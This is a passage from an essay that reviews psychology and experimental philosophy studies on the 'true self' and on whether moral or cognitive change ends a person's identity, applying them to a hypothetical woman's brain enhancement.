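The leading explanation for the asymmetry is that people assume everyone's true self is morally good. They therefore think a cruel man who becomes kind is showing his real character, while a kind man who becomes cruel is moving away from it. Tobia finds the same idea in an episode of *Star Trek* where a transporter splits Captain Kirk into a good man and a bad one. Neither is much like the original, but the crew call the good one "Captain Kirk" and the bad one "the impostor".

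Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this belief in *Value judgments and the true self*. Participants read about people who had changed in a morally good, bad or neutral way, and judged whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self or from a more superficial part. They credited good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. Chambers (2025) explains in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that people are known to overrate their own abilities and achievements, so a flattering view of one's *own* true self might be just another example of this. But Newman and colleagues' participants took the same generous view of other people, even though the descriptions stressed that the person was different from the participant in almost every way.

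*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of these studies with 803 Americans, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection began. It confirmed the main finding but found a smaller effect. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, the type of change accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in their answers, down from 39% in the original study (partial eta squared of 0.20 and 0.39). When they answered on a rating scale, partial eta squared fell from 0.33 to 0.22. The original study probably overestimated the effect, but a fifth of the variation is still a lot for a psychology experiment.

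In the second study, liberals were more likely than conservatives to attribute a change towards liberal values to the true self, and the reverse was true for changes towards conservative values. This effect was small in 2014, at 0.04, and was 0.35 in the replication. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee and Feldman removed names and genders from the stories, used a different rating scale and let participants describe themselves as independent. But the effect clearly replicated. Participants also had a weaker tendency to see changes as truer to the self if the changes fitted what they took to be social norms.

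When people say that someone has improved and is therefore still herself, they are using their own standard of improvement. Suppose an upgrade left Ana caring about every stranger as much as about her sister. Some philosophers would call that moral progress, but her sister, who would be judging whether this was still Ana, probably wouldn't.

### When the change is one's own

In most of these experiments people judge someone else, but *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics, such as honesty, sense of humour and memories of time with family. One group imagined each characteristic improving, another imagined it getting worse, and a third imagined that it would simply "change". Everyone rated each change on a slider from 0 (they would still truly be themselves) to 100 (they wouldn't be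 themselves at all).

Improvements averaged 27, deteriorations 50 and unspecified changes 44. Improvements counted as less of a break in every category, but the gap was much larger for morality and personality than for preferences, experiences and memories. People told only that they would change reacted almost as if they had been told they would get worse. Telling a patient that an operation "will change you" may therefore alarm her more than telling her what will get better.

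If belief in a good true self were the whole explanation, improvement should preserve the sense of self whatever change the person expected. Molouki and Bartels tested this in a second study. Each of 299 participants picked characteristics that they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse, then imagined all three outcomes for each one. Higher numbers mean feeling less like oneself.

| Imagined outcome | Expected to improve | Expected to stay the same | Expected to get worse |
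|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 18.8 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| Stays the same | 34.2 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| Gets worse | 69.1 | 72.3 | 39.5 |

In the last column, where people expected a trait to decline, an improvement was about as disruptive as the decline. In the first column, staying the same was more disruptive than improving, even though someone who stays the same is by definition more similar to her present self. The traits that people expected to worsen were often memories, which matter less to identity anyway, but the pattern persisted in a later study that adjusted for the type of trait and for how good it already was.

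Desires had a similar effect. In a third study, participants who wanted a trait to improve gave an average rating of 14.7 if it improved and 32.8 if it stayed the same. When participants wanted the trait to stay the same and it improved, the average was only 18.0.

Molouki and Bartels conclude that people compare a change with the path they expect their lives to follow, which usually, but not always, leads to improvement. They give the example of an iceberg, which can remain the same iceberg after shrinking but not after growing, while the reverse is true of a child. This explanation is compatible with the one based on people's belief that they are good underneath, since that belief may be partly why they expect to improve. The two explanations make different predictions when a change is both good and unexpected, and radical enhancement would be very unexpected.

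*For Whom Do Moral Changes Matter* (Everett, Skorburg and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people judge changes in themselves, a friend and a stranger in the same way, and considers the type and direction of the change. Comparing the averages in Molouki and Bartels's study with those in Tobia's can't answer this question, because the two studies used different scales and very different changes.

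### Addiction and recovery

Many people have watched a friend become addicted to drugs, and some have watched one recover, whereas a transplanted conscience is hypothetical. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies on cases of addiction and recovery, with 3,620 American participants in total. Participants rated how much someone had changed as a person on four scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

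The first study compared a man who becomes addicted with one who recovers. The averages were 74 and 65, which fits the direction-of-change effect. But in the second study the averages were nearly equal. When the researchers repeated the first study with more people, the gap shrank to less than 4 points (*d* = 0.19) and could have been due to chance. The stories described the man's cravings and withdrawal symptoms but included little about his moral character, so readers had to infer what sort of friend he had become.

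The effect was more reliable when the stories spelled out the moral change. In the fourth study, 1,178 people each read about one of five characters who became morally better or worse by starting or stopping a drug. For some characters, the drug was a recreational one that made them worse, and for others it was a medicine that made them better. Participants also rated how far the character had moved from their true self.

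| What happened to the character | Changed as a person | Distance from true self |
|---|---|---|
| Started a recreational drug and got worse | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| Stopped a recreational drug and got better | 68.1 | 26.6 |
| Stopped a medicine and got worse | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Started a medicine and got better | 64.2 | 37.6 |

Participants thought a character who took a medicine and became a better person had changed less than one who stopped taking it and got worse. This is mildly encouraging for enhancement because it suggests that people don't automatically see a drug-assisted self as false.

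Direction affects the two columns very differently, though. It shifts judgments about the true self by as much as 55 points, but judgments about how much the person has changed by only 8 or 9. Participants thought that someone who gave up drugs and became a better person had changed a great deal and had also come close to who they really were. If judgments of personal change depended mainly on belief in a good true self, the columns should look more alike.

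The sixth study tested whether it matters if the person wanted the change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who is glad to want the drug from one who wishes he didn't, and on a view like his, a change someone endorses should leave him more himself. Earp and colleagues told 636 people about a man whom a medicine makes morally better or worse. In some versions he had wanted to become that kind of person, and in others he hadn't. When he hadn't wanted this, change ratings averaged 83.0 if he got worse and 76.6 if he got better. When he had, they averaged 75.5 and 76.0, so direction made no difference to these ratings, though it still made a large difference to ratings of the true self.

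Gage and John changed because of accidents, whereas Ana would be choosing her upgrade, perhaps after years of wanting it. If the sixth study's result holds more generally, improvements may have less of an advantage over deteriorations when people choose the change, because a chosen deterioration already counts as less of a break than an unchosen one. But this is one study, and its story about a man who wants to be a "bad boy" is rather odd.

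### Why curing a psychopath scores so high

One earlier result, from the pill study by Strohminger and Nichols, seems to point the other way. Removing psychopathy scored 73.6% and removing pedophilia 70.4%, but removing empathy scored only 64.3%. People apparently thought that losing empathy, which nearly everyone would dread, altered a person less than either of the other two changes, which nearly everyone would welcome.

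Part of the answer is that participants in the studies answered different questions. Those in the pill study rated how different the person had become, which is close to what Earp and colleagues asked about addiction. Recovering addicts also scored high on that question, but low on distance from their true selves. A participant who set the slider at 74% for a cured psychopath may have meant that the cure transformed him, without thinking that anyone had ceased to exist. Art and Bart disagree about whether someone has ceased to exist.

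This explains why cures can score high, but not why they scored higher than losing empathy. When Earp and colleagues' participants rated change, they still gave slightly lower scores to improvements. Cures probably scored higher partly because the pills don't form matched pairs. Tobia takes the same two characters, one extremely kind and one extremely cruel, and swaps their order. In the pill study, every pill removes something, and no pill gives anyone psychopathy. Psychopathy is also broader than a lack of empathy, since people associate it with lying, manipulation and an absence of remorse. A man who lost only his empathy could still keep his promises and pay his debts. Curing psychopathy would therefore be the larger change, and its size could outweigh the effect of its being an improvement.

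What people think the person was like to begin with also matters. In the discussion on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Katrina Sifferd describes a patient who first showed pedophilic behaviour in his forties. Doctors found a tumour at the front of his brain. The behaviour disappeared when they removed the tumour and came back when it did. Another contributor, Jennifer Rowe, regards him as the same man throughout, with "a terrible new behavioral appendage". Removing his pedophilia gave his family back the person they knew. The pill study doesn't specify how long anyone had had the trait, and participants may well have pictured a lifelong psychopath, who would have no earlier, better self to return to.

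A fair test would compare the pill that cures psychopathy with one that causes it. If the direction-of-change effect holds, the pill that causes psychopathy should score above 73.6%. Until someone runs that comparison, the pill study is a reason not to overstate the effect, since a big enough improvement can seem to alter someone more than a smaller change for the worse.

### From kinder to cleverer

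Tobia's experiments change how kind a person is or what the person thinks should happen to an estate, but never how intelligent the person is. Tobia argues that the result extends to cognitive enhancement because people are likely to see enhancement as an improvement, and therefore to see the enhanced person as the same. He cites interviews in which patients facing brain surgery were not worried about its effect on their identity, and suggests that this may be because they expected to get better. That is possible, but people who need brain surgery also have more urgent worries.

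Tobia's best example is Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, has an operation that makes him exceptionally intelligent until the effect wears off. Tobia notes that readers tend to accept the brilliant Charlie as the same man, and that one critic sees the brilliance as Charlie's "real identity, hitherto suppressed". Another critic describes the decline as a moment of death. Yet Charlie ends up very like he was at the beginning, so the rise and the fall are changes of about the same size. If readers judged only by the size of the change, they should react to both in the same way.

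The novel has two weaknesses as evidence about radical enhancement. First, as Tobia himself mentions, the operation also makes Charlie more cruel and selfish, so it isn't a pure gain in ability. Second, Charlie starts with a disability, and it is easy to think of a disability as holding a person back and of the operation as releasing an intelligence that was there all along. Ana has no disability, and few people would think the clinic had merely uncovered in her a reasoner far beyond any human who has ever lived.

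The true-self explanation therefore gives cognitive enhancement less support than it first seems to. People imagine the true self as morally good, and in the reincarnation study they usually chose moral traits over intelligence as the part that survives. Becoming kinder brings someone closer to that self, but becoming smarter may move her neither closer nor further away, in which case the explanation gives no reason to count a purely cognitive change as more or less of a break.

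There are some hints that direction matters for ability too. In the study of the old friend, becoming forgetful scored 9 points higher than remembering experiences more vividly, though the two changes weren't matched for size. Molouki and Bartels included "intelligence level" among their 40 characteristics, but they counted it as part of personality and didn't report it separately from traits like friendliness and reliability. For personality as a whole, improvement had a large advantage over deterioration. They also suggest that a student starting college might feel *more* herself as her intellectual ability grows, because she already thinks of herself as a scholar in the making. All of this concerns the improvements people make in ordinary life.

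Whether a gain in ability counts as an improvement may also depend on who has it. In their chapter on bioethics, Earp and colleagues imagine a society that thinks a good woman should be submissive. People there might think a procedure that increased intelligence and independence improved men but corrupted women, and conclude that it threatened only the women's identity. The example is hypothetical, but it follows from the finding that observers judge the true self by their own values. They could therefore see a moral change, for better or worse, where the clinic intended only a gain in ability.

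The expected-path explanation is less favourable to Ana. On The Brains Blog, Tobia gives the example of a two-year-old who speaks in one- or two-word sentences and grows into a very articulate adult. Nobody doubts that this is the same person, despite the vast change, because children are supposed to develop that way. He predicts that people would be less sure about an articulate adult who gradually came to speak like a two-year-old. Nobody is supposed to develop a mind a thousand times more powerful at forty. If people accept improvements because they fit the normal course of a life, they have no such reason to accept an upgrade on that scale, even a welcome one.

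Tobia thinks some improvements would be too great to survive. He quotes Aristotle's remark that no one would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming someone else, such as a god. Experiments have not yet shown how great an improvement must be before people count it as replacement, because even the kindest version of Phineas in them is still recognisably a railway worker.

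## Whether the studies measure survival or similarity

What people mean when they deny that Jim or Phineas is "the same person" matters more to Ana than how often they deny it. If they mean only that he has changed a great deal, the experiments measured similarity and provide little evidence about replacement. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised this objection in *Nothing Personal* (2018), arguing that many of the experiments fail to distinguish similarity from personal identity and so can't support researchers' conclusions about how ordinary people think of identity.

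Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) summarise the argument in *The moral self and moral duties* with the example of Jim, who would still owe his debts and wouldn't need a new passport after losing his conscience. The objection is compatible with the moral self effect, since losing his conscience may well make someone less like himself than losing his memories does, but it implies that no degree of dissimilarity amounts to death.

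### "Eliminate the person"

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, accept the distinction but think people do mean that the person has gone. They use Starmans and Bloom's example of Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at 20 and then becomes a psychopath who robs shops and kicks dogs. If the story is reversed, the two Bobs differ just as much, but people say that the reformed Bob is still the same person. De Freitas and colleagues report that in their own analyses, beliefs about a morally good essence explained such judgments, while ratings of similarity did not.

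That is good evidence that people aren't just comparing Bob's traits before and after, but it doesn't show that they think the nasty Bob is someone new. In a rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept both the asymmetry and the explanation. But even if becoming bad is the larger transformation, Bob can still be the same man afterward. Kindness could be the most important thing about him, and he could still exist without it.

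De Freitas and colleagues also argue that families mean it literally when they say someone is gone. When people close to Gage called him "no longer Gage", they presumably felt that the man they loved was no longer present, and relatives of people with dementia may feel that only a shell remains. Starmans and Bloom reply that nobody takes "I'm just not myself today" literally. They accept that a person might cease to exist in severe dementia while the body lives on. But severe dementia destroys most of a mind, so we can't infer from it whether losing goodness alone would end a person's existence.

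Another argument draws on *psychological essentialism*, the tendency to think that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. People treat morally good traits as innate, stable and revealing of who someone really is, and removing an essential feature disrupts a thing's identity more than removing a peripheral one. De Freitas and colleagues conclude, "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." But the evidence that losing goodness disrupts a person's identity comes from the same ratings whose meaning is in dispute.

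The best argument against Starmans and Bloom is that passports and taxes belong to a person's legal identity, which follows a body with a certain birth date and history. If Bob turns bad, people could think that he has gone and still expect his body's new occupant to pay his taxes. Starmans and Bloom answer that legal identity partly depends on intuitions about personal identity. If Bob died and surgeons put Fred's brain into his body, we would give the man who looked like Bob a new name and legal identity, but nobody proposes doing that for people who turn bad.

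If De Freitas and colleagues are right about this, debts alone can't settle the matter. But their position is then hard to test, because once they set aside taxes, birthdays and bodies, it isn't clear how someone who believes Bob has gone would differ from someone using strong language about a man who has changed. They don't offer a test, though other researchers have tried several.

### Better questions

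Lithuanian has two expressions for "the same". When speakers contrast them, *tas pats* means the very same individual and *toks pats* means the same in qualities. As Everett and colleagues explain, Berniūnas and Dranseika used the pair to check an earlier claim that people think a person can't survive without their memories. With the ambiguity removed, Lithuanian participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. A later experiment in Lithuanian, run by a team that included two of the researchers who discovered the moral self effect, looked at changes in moral capacities. It found that when people call a morally altered person dramatically different, they mean that his qualities have changed greatly but he is still the same individual.

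In four experiments, researchers used simple cases about objects to teach 2,446 English speakers both meanings of "same", then asked which one applied to a person who had changed. The first two experiments showed that the earlier findings are best understood as judgments about similarity. In the other two, the researchers looked for changes that people do count as replacement. Most participants saw a numerically different person when the original person's whole brain, or soul, had been replaced with someone else's. This check is important because a method that always produced the answer "same individual" could not distinguish survival from replacement. A substantial minority still said the individual was the same, perhaps because the body had not changed.

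In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues avoid teaching participants anything. They point out that we ordinarily express numerical identity by using the same name or pronoun throughout a story. If *he* robbed an orchard as a boy and *he* became a general in old age, the story is about one man, even if the general barely resembles the boy.

Schwenkler and colleagues gave Tobia's Phineas story to 301 people, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn. After the usual question about Art and Bart, participants said how many people the story described, apart from those two and the doctors. They also rated whether the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn, and whether *he* was originally kind (or cruel) and then had an accident that made him the opposite. The direction-of-change effect appeared on the Art and Bart question, with averages of 3.32 when Phineas got worse and 2.65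 when he improved, but did not appear on any of the others. The researchers left out 33 participants who had counted three or more people. Among the rest, 92.0% counted one person when Phineas turned cruel and 93.1% did when he turned kind.

Schwenkler and colleagues' second study used the story of Jim the accountant and had a final sample of 171 people. They changed the wording to say that the patient *has* no conscience, instead of having *lost* it, because only someone who already existed can lose something. This should have made it easier to deny that the patient was Jim.

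| Jim after the transplant | "He is still Jim" (1 = strongly agree, 7 = strongly disagree) | "He was born in Chicago" (same scale) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks and acts as before | 1.93 | 1.23 | 86.0% |
| Has no memories | 2.73 | 1.22 | 90.9% |
| Has no conscience | 3.22 | 1.14 | 93.2% |

The first column follows the usual order, although the gap between amnesia and a missing conscience could be due to chance. The differences in the other two columns could also be due to chance. About nine in ten people thought that the story was about one person and that he came from Chicago, even when he had lost his conscience.

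A follower of Locke could accept most of this. Locke distinguished being the same *man* (the same human being) from being the same *person*, and participants who count people or give a birthplace may be thinking of the human being. Schwenkler and colleagues also didn't include a case in which most people should count two, such as one where the whole brain comes from someone else, so we don't know how big a change would have to be to alter participants' answers. The experiments with objects provide some of this missing evidence, since most people in them reported a new individual in an old body when the whole brain came from someone else. A follower of Locke would also find it hard to explain why participants agreed so readily that *he* was kind and then became cruel.

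### Who pays the loan

Starmans and Bloom assume that people would still hold a man without a conscience to his debts. *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Two of the researchers, including Strohminger, had run experiments that the objection targets. They told 289 Americans about J—, a fundamentally good person who takes out a $10,000 loan and gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank. Later, after a head injury and a transplant of brain tissue, the patient wakes up either without a moral conscience or unable to remember how to swim.

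Participants thought that losing a conscience made J— much more of a different person than forgetting how to swim did. But whichever faculty the patient had lost, 87% thought the patient still had to repay the loan and 92% thought the patient had to pay the ticket. Forgetting how to swim is a poor substitute for amnesia, so this doesn't tell us much about Ana's memory-erasing upgrade. The result for the loss of conscience is what Starmans and Bloom would predict.

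It isn't decisive, because people might think that J— has gone and that her debts stay with her body. To test this, Protzko and colleagues wrote stories in which surgeons swap two people's brains. In the first, Jane owes $2,000 and participants decide which bank account it should come from. Of the 257 who thought someone still had to pay, 50% took it all from the account the researchers assigned to Jane's body, and 21% took it all from the one they assigned to her mind. This doesn't clearly show that people think Jane stays with her body, because the account assigned to her body is the one she had before the accident. Anyone who thinks that Jane went with her brain and still owns that account would choose it too.

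The next study included a question without this problem. In it, 1,500 American adults read a similar story about John, who has been cheating on his taxes and faces a fine and 20 months in prison. Among participants who understood that his memories had gone with his brain, 41% assigned the whole prison term to the man with John's brain and only 11% assigned it to the man with John's body. For the fine, the figures were 35% and 26%. Many others divided the punishment between the two men.

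Protzko and colleagues later put similar questions to 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. Asked where John was after the swap, 40% placed him in the room with his old body, compared with 32% of laypeople. The researchers suggest that professionals favour the body because it is easier to identify and to hold to a contract. Participants could also place John in both rooms, although De Freitas and Rips, in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, found that most people settle on one individual when they have any reason to favour him. These results fit slightly awkwardly with Starmans and Bloom's assumption that a man with Fred's brain and Bob's body would get a new legal identity.

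Participants' answers about John's location correlated at about 0.45 (1 would be a perfect match) with their answers about who owed his fine and had to honour his work contract. Judgments about debts are therefore a usable but imperfect guide to who people think someone is. They make it unlikely that most participants thought J— had been replaced. For that to be true, the great majority would have to believe that a new person inherits the old one's debts along with her body, but when John's mind and body were separated, only a minority said the body owed the whole fine. A better reason for caution is that nobody else in J—'s story could repay the bank, and participants may have disliked letting it lose its money.

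### Duties to someone close

Everett and colleagues tried a more personal test, based on the special duties people have to their mothers because of who their mothers are. If people think a mother who loses her conscience is gone, they should feel less bound by those duties, but if they think she is only less like herself, they should feel as bound as before.

In one study, 290 Americans each chose someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version both patients thought and acted as they had before, in another both lost all their memories, and in the third both lost their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one. They then learned that both patients were dying and that there was only enough medicine for one. In a second study, 288 people instead chose whether to take one of the patients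 home and nurse them until they died.

| What the patients lost | First study: neither is my loved one | First study: save neither | Second study: neither is my loved one | Second study: care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

In the first study, nearly a quarter of participants would let both patients die if they had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people are thinking at least partly about identity. But the story says these patients show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture people they used to care about. Someone might hesitate to save such a patient because he is dangerous, while still believing he is the same person. People often cut ties with violent husbands and brothers without thinking these men have become someone else.

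The answers about identity and duty don't match well either. At least 17% of participants in the conscience version must have said neither patient was their loved one and then chosen to save one anyway. In the second study, identity judgments did not differ reliably between the three versions, and Everett and colleagues can't explain why the usual effect was missing. Yet participants felt less duty to care for a patient who had lost memories or a conscience than for one who had lost nothing. So a sense of duty can weaken even when people don't think identity has changed, which undermines the test.

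Everett and colleagues also doubt that similarity and identity can be fully separated. They suggest that statutes of limitations exist partly because offenders change so much over time, and they note that Parfit's psychological connectedness includes shared character as well as memory. This is a fair point about what matters in survival, which may come in degrees, but it gives no reason to think that a debtor who has changed a lot no longer exists.

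### Failing to be oneself

If nearly everyone thinks that Phineas is still there, it is puzzling that people give different answers depending on whether he got better or worse. Knobe argues in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that similarity can't easily explain this, because a kind man is exactly as unlike a cruel man as the cruel man is unlike him. The same asymmetry appears for things that have no moral character. People are readier to say that an imaginary physics paper is no longer really the same paper if all its good parts are cut than if all its bad parts are. Researchers have found this for universities, nations and rock bands too.

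Knobe's explanation starts with a physics professor who runs experiments and publishes papers but clings to her theory whatever the evidence. People agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but also that, if you think about what being a scientist really means, she isn't one. They seem to have two criteria for the word, one based on plain facts about what she does and the other on the values central to science. Philosophers and psychologists call an idea with two such criteria a *dual character concept*. Plenty of ideas don't work like this. It makes no sense to people, for example, to say that a woman is clearly someone's second cousin but ultimately not one at all.

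Knobe thinks being Phineas, like being a scientist, can be judged by two criteria. By the factual criterion, the man after the accident is obviously Phineas, and a bank would still give him access to Phineas's account. By the second, he is truly Phineas only if he embodies the values that define Phineas. The second criterion differs from similarity because Phineas himself can fall short of those values and later come closer to them, whereas nothing can be more similar to Phineas than Phineas himself. A cruel man who becomes kind can therefore seem more himself than he was before.

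To test this, Knobe asked 205 people to rate a single sentence saying that the man after the accident is clearly still Phineas in one sense but ultimately not truly Phineas at all. Agreement averaged 5.5 out of 7 when Phineas had turned cruel and 4.6 when he had turned kind. Knobe attributes the lower average to disagreement about whether a cruel man is cruel or good deep down. Readers of the version in which Phineas turned cruel evidently found the sentence easier to accept than Bart's claim that Phineas was dead.

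But the sentence makes two claims, and participants may have liked it because it sounds like a sensible compromise. The 4.6 is also a little awkward because it is above the midpoint. People leaned slightly towards agreeing that even the reformed man wasn't truly Phineas, although many of them should have thought he had found himself.

The evidence on practical consequences better supports Knobe. He describes an experiment about Robin, who signs a document refusing resuscitation if she is ever in a certain medical condition. Dementia later takes away either her good traits or her bad ones. Losing her good traits did not make participants less willing to apply her instructions to the patient who was left, as it should have if they thought the original Robin had ceased to exist. Knobe doesn't deny that similarity can have practical effects. In another study he cites, people were less inclined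 to punish someone for an old misdeed if that person's psychology had changed a lot since. But he thinks this is separate from what people express when they say that someone "isn't really Phineas".

### How little survival seems to take

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they would survive. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports two experiments that did this with yes-or-no questions. In some stories, surgeons transfer your brain to a new body, and the operation either preserves your memories, beliefs and values or goes wrong and leaves none of them. In others, doctors wipe your brain to stop an infection. Depending on the version, participants said whether they would survive or whether they would feel painful injections given afterwards.

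The researchers excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing comprehension questions, which left 733 people in the first experiment and 1,109 in the second. In every version, a majority said they would survive or feel the pain, even when neither their psychology nor their body carried over. Losing their psychology reduced the majority in some versions, but it made no difference when the researchers added that no stream of consciousness would connect the patient before and after the procedure.

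The paper suggests that people may believe in something like a featureless soul, which can persist without any particular memories or body. Or they may have three concepts of survival: a minimal one, one tied to responsibility and self-concern, and one that follows the body and helps us keep track of people in daily life. The minimal concept would then lead most people to say that they survive, and they would be surer when the other two also apply.

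"Survive" is also ambiguous. When a surgeon says that a patient survived an operation, it means only that the patient came out alive, and participants may have meant no more than that. Asking about pain avoids this problem, but the stories still call the patient "you", which makes it hard to answer that you aren't there any more. In part of the second experiment, the researchers gave the patient who wakes up a separate name to help participants imagine a new person. This lowered the majority in only one version, and 62.5% of participants said that they were the person with the new name.

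These majorities may seem to conflict with the finding that most people see a new individual when someone else's brain replaces the original. One possible explanation is that people still count someone as the same individual after she loses almost everything, unless another person's mind replaces hers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. If it is right, people would probably still count Ana as the same individual after the clinic's upgrades, because none of them would put anyone else's mind in her head.

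### What this means for Ana's three upgrades

The four readings of the evidence make different predictions about how people would see the woman in the recovery room.

| Reading | Plain upgrade | Memory-erasing upgrade | Indifference upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not the same person" is literal | Ana survives | Ana probably survives | Ana has gone, though her legal identity remains |
| It means "very different" | Ana survives and may be very different | Ana survives and is very different | Ana survives and is probably the most different |
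| "Same person" has two criteria | She is Ana, and truly Ana if her values are unchanged | She is Ana, and probably truly Ana | She is Ana, but not truly Ana |
| Survival takes very little | Ana survives | Ana survives, though fewer people are sure | Ana survives |

None of these readings predicts that a gain in reasoning ability would replace Ana just because it is large. The similarity reading allows the plain upgrade to make her seem different to any degree. If her mind became a thousand times more powerful, her sister might find her extremely different, but on that reading she would still be Ana and still have a loan to repay. On the literal reading, her survival depends on her goodness, which the plain upgrade doesn't change.

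The memory-erasing upgrade is harder to classify. Under a strict memory rule it would count as replacement, but the Lithuanian results and the counting study suggest that most people don't apply such a rule. Ana's sister might still feel that she had lost Ana, since the woman who woke up wouldn't know her.

Only the literal reading predicts that the indifference upgrade would replace Ana, and most of the evidence is against that reading. People say that there is only one person in the story, that his birthplace is the same and that he still owes his old debts. Knobe's reading fits these answers and also explains why Ana's sister might sincerely say of the woman in the recovery room, "That isn't Ana." We could find out what the sister meant by asking whether she still owes that woman an apology for something she did to Ana when they were children.

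## How people judge enhanced abilities

Jim and Phineas never asked to change, and neither became cleverer. In studies of enhancement, someone deliberately uses a drug or device to get better at something, as Ana would. In most of these studies, researchers ask people whether they would use such a product, or what they would think of someone who did. These questions differ from asking whether the user survives, but the answers show which gains make people uneasy and suggest some of the reasons.

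### Traits people would rather leave alone

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. The researchers also asked people how fundamental each of 19 traits is to personal identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people considered kindness the most fundamental, followed by empathy and self-confidence. They considered reflexes the least fundamental, followed in order by rote memory, wakefulness, foreign language ability, maths ability and memory for events.

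This ranking resembles the one in Strohminger and Nichols's evidence for the moral self effect, published six years later. The main difference is that here mood, motivation and self-confidence, which aren't moral traits, came just below kindness and empathy.

Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people consider fundamental, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Moral disapproval doesn't seem to be the reason, because how morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

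It is tempting to read this reluctance as a fear of being replaced, but the researchers' work on advertising counts against that. Some taglines presented a drug as *enabling* the fundamental self and others as *enhancing* it. The "enabling" taglines made people more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait, and the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. A person who believed that a pill would end her existence would hardly change her mind because of a slogan. More likely, people worried that the confidence they got from a pill wouldn't really be theirs, and the word "enabling" suggested that it had been in them all along. (Whether a company ought to use such a slogan is another matter.)

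Reasoning ability wasn't on the list. The closest traits, maths ability and concentration, were both in the bottom half, so people would probably accept a modest version of Ana's plain upgrade more readily than a pill that made them kinder. But the clinic is offering a mind a thousand times more powerful, and someone who would happily take a pill to concentrate in a lecture might still refuse that.

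### Repair and enhancement, for oneself and for others

Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, took the eight most fundamental ("core") and eight least fundamental ("peripheral") traits from that list. They described a fictitious brain stimulation device, Ceremode, each version of which improves one ability without side effects. Of the 894 people in the final sample, 449 rated how likely they were to use Ceremode on themselves and 445 rated how likely they were to use it on others, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They gave ratings both for enhancing a healthy person and for repairing the damage after a brain injury.

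People were about 0.4 points more willing to repair than to enhance. They were also slightly more willing to use the device on others than on themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Whether a trait was core or peripheral made almost no difference on average (0.006 points). Medaglia and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier work on drugs, and suggest that people may think differently about brain stimulation because it is newer and less familiar.

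Their own estimates suggest a simpler explanation. The overall average combines two groups whose preferences ran in opposite directions.

| Estimated difference in willingness, on the 5-point scale | Deciding for oneself | Deciding for others |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing rather than repairing | −0.16 | −0.63 |
| Changing core rather than peripheral traits | −0.17 | +0.18 |

Riis and colleagues asked people only about their own traits, so their results are comparable to the column for oneself. In that column, people are again more reluctant to change core traits, although the effect is small. The pattern reverses when people decide for someone else.

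The researchers suggest that participants would give others more kindness, but not themselves, because they wanted to restore the "true selves" of people with brain injuries and found it hard to imagine having lost their own. That may be part of the explanation, but the instructions also said that supplies were limited and asked participants to use the whole scale, so the ratings partly reflect priorities. A participant may have thought that she was already kind enough and that her neighbours could be kinder.

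The moral ratings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that enhancement destroys people. Participants found it more acceptable to change core traits than peripheral ones, and the median participant in every condition agreed that the use was acceptable. If they had thought making a healthy man more empathetic would replace him with someone else, they would presumably have objected.

### Cleverer people who seem like robots

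In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) studied whether people *dehumanize* others who use products to enhance their mental abilities. By dehumanizing, they mean denying that a person has emotional ability and likening that person to a robot. In the first of their three studies, people dehumanized consumers who used a product to raise their mental abilities beyond normal levels, but not those who used the same product to restore abilities they had lost. Dehumanization also made people less interested in using the products themselves.

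The technology alone can't explain the result, because the products were the same. The direction-of-change effect can't explain it either, since both kinds of user improved. A better explanation is that people compare a change with the expected course of a life. Someone who recovers her memory after an illness is returning to that course, while a healthy person who goes beyond normal is leaving it.

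In their second study, Castelo and colleagues emphasised that a person can use the product out of a wish to help others, and people no longer dehumanized the user in the same way. In the third study, they tried this message in an online advertising campaign, and the results supported it.

This finding has at least two explanations. People may assume that high ability leaves less room for feeling, and a kind motive then reassures them. Or they may be judging the sort of person who would want an advantage over everyone else, and not care about the ability at all. This would also explain the first study's result, since restoring a lost ability doesn't suggest that kind of ambition. If motive is what matters, people might see Ana as warm however clever she became, provided she wanted the upgrade to find a treatment for her sister's illness. If ability itself is the problem, a good motive might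 help with a modest gain but not with an enormous one.

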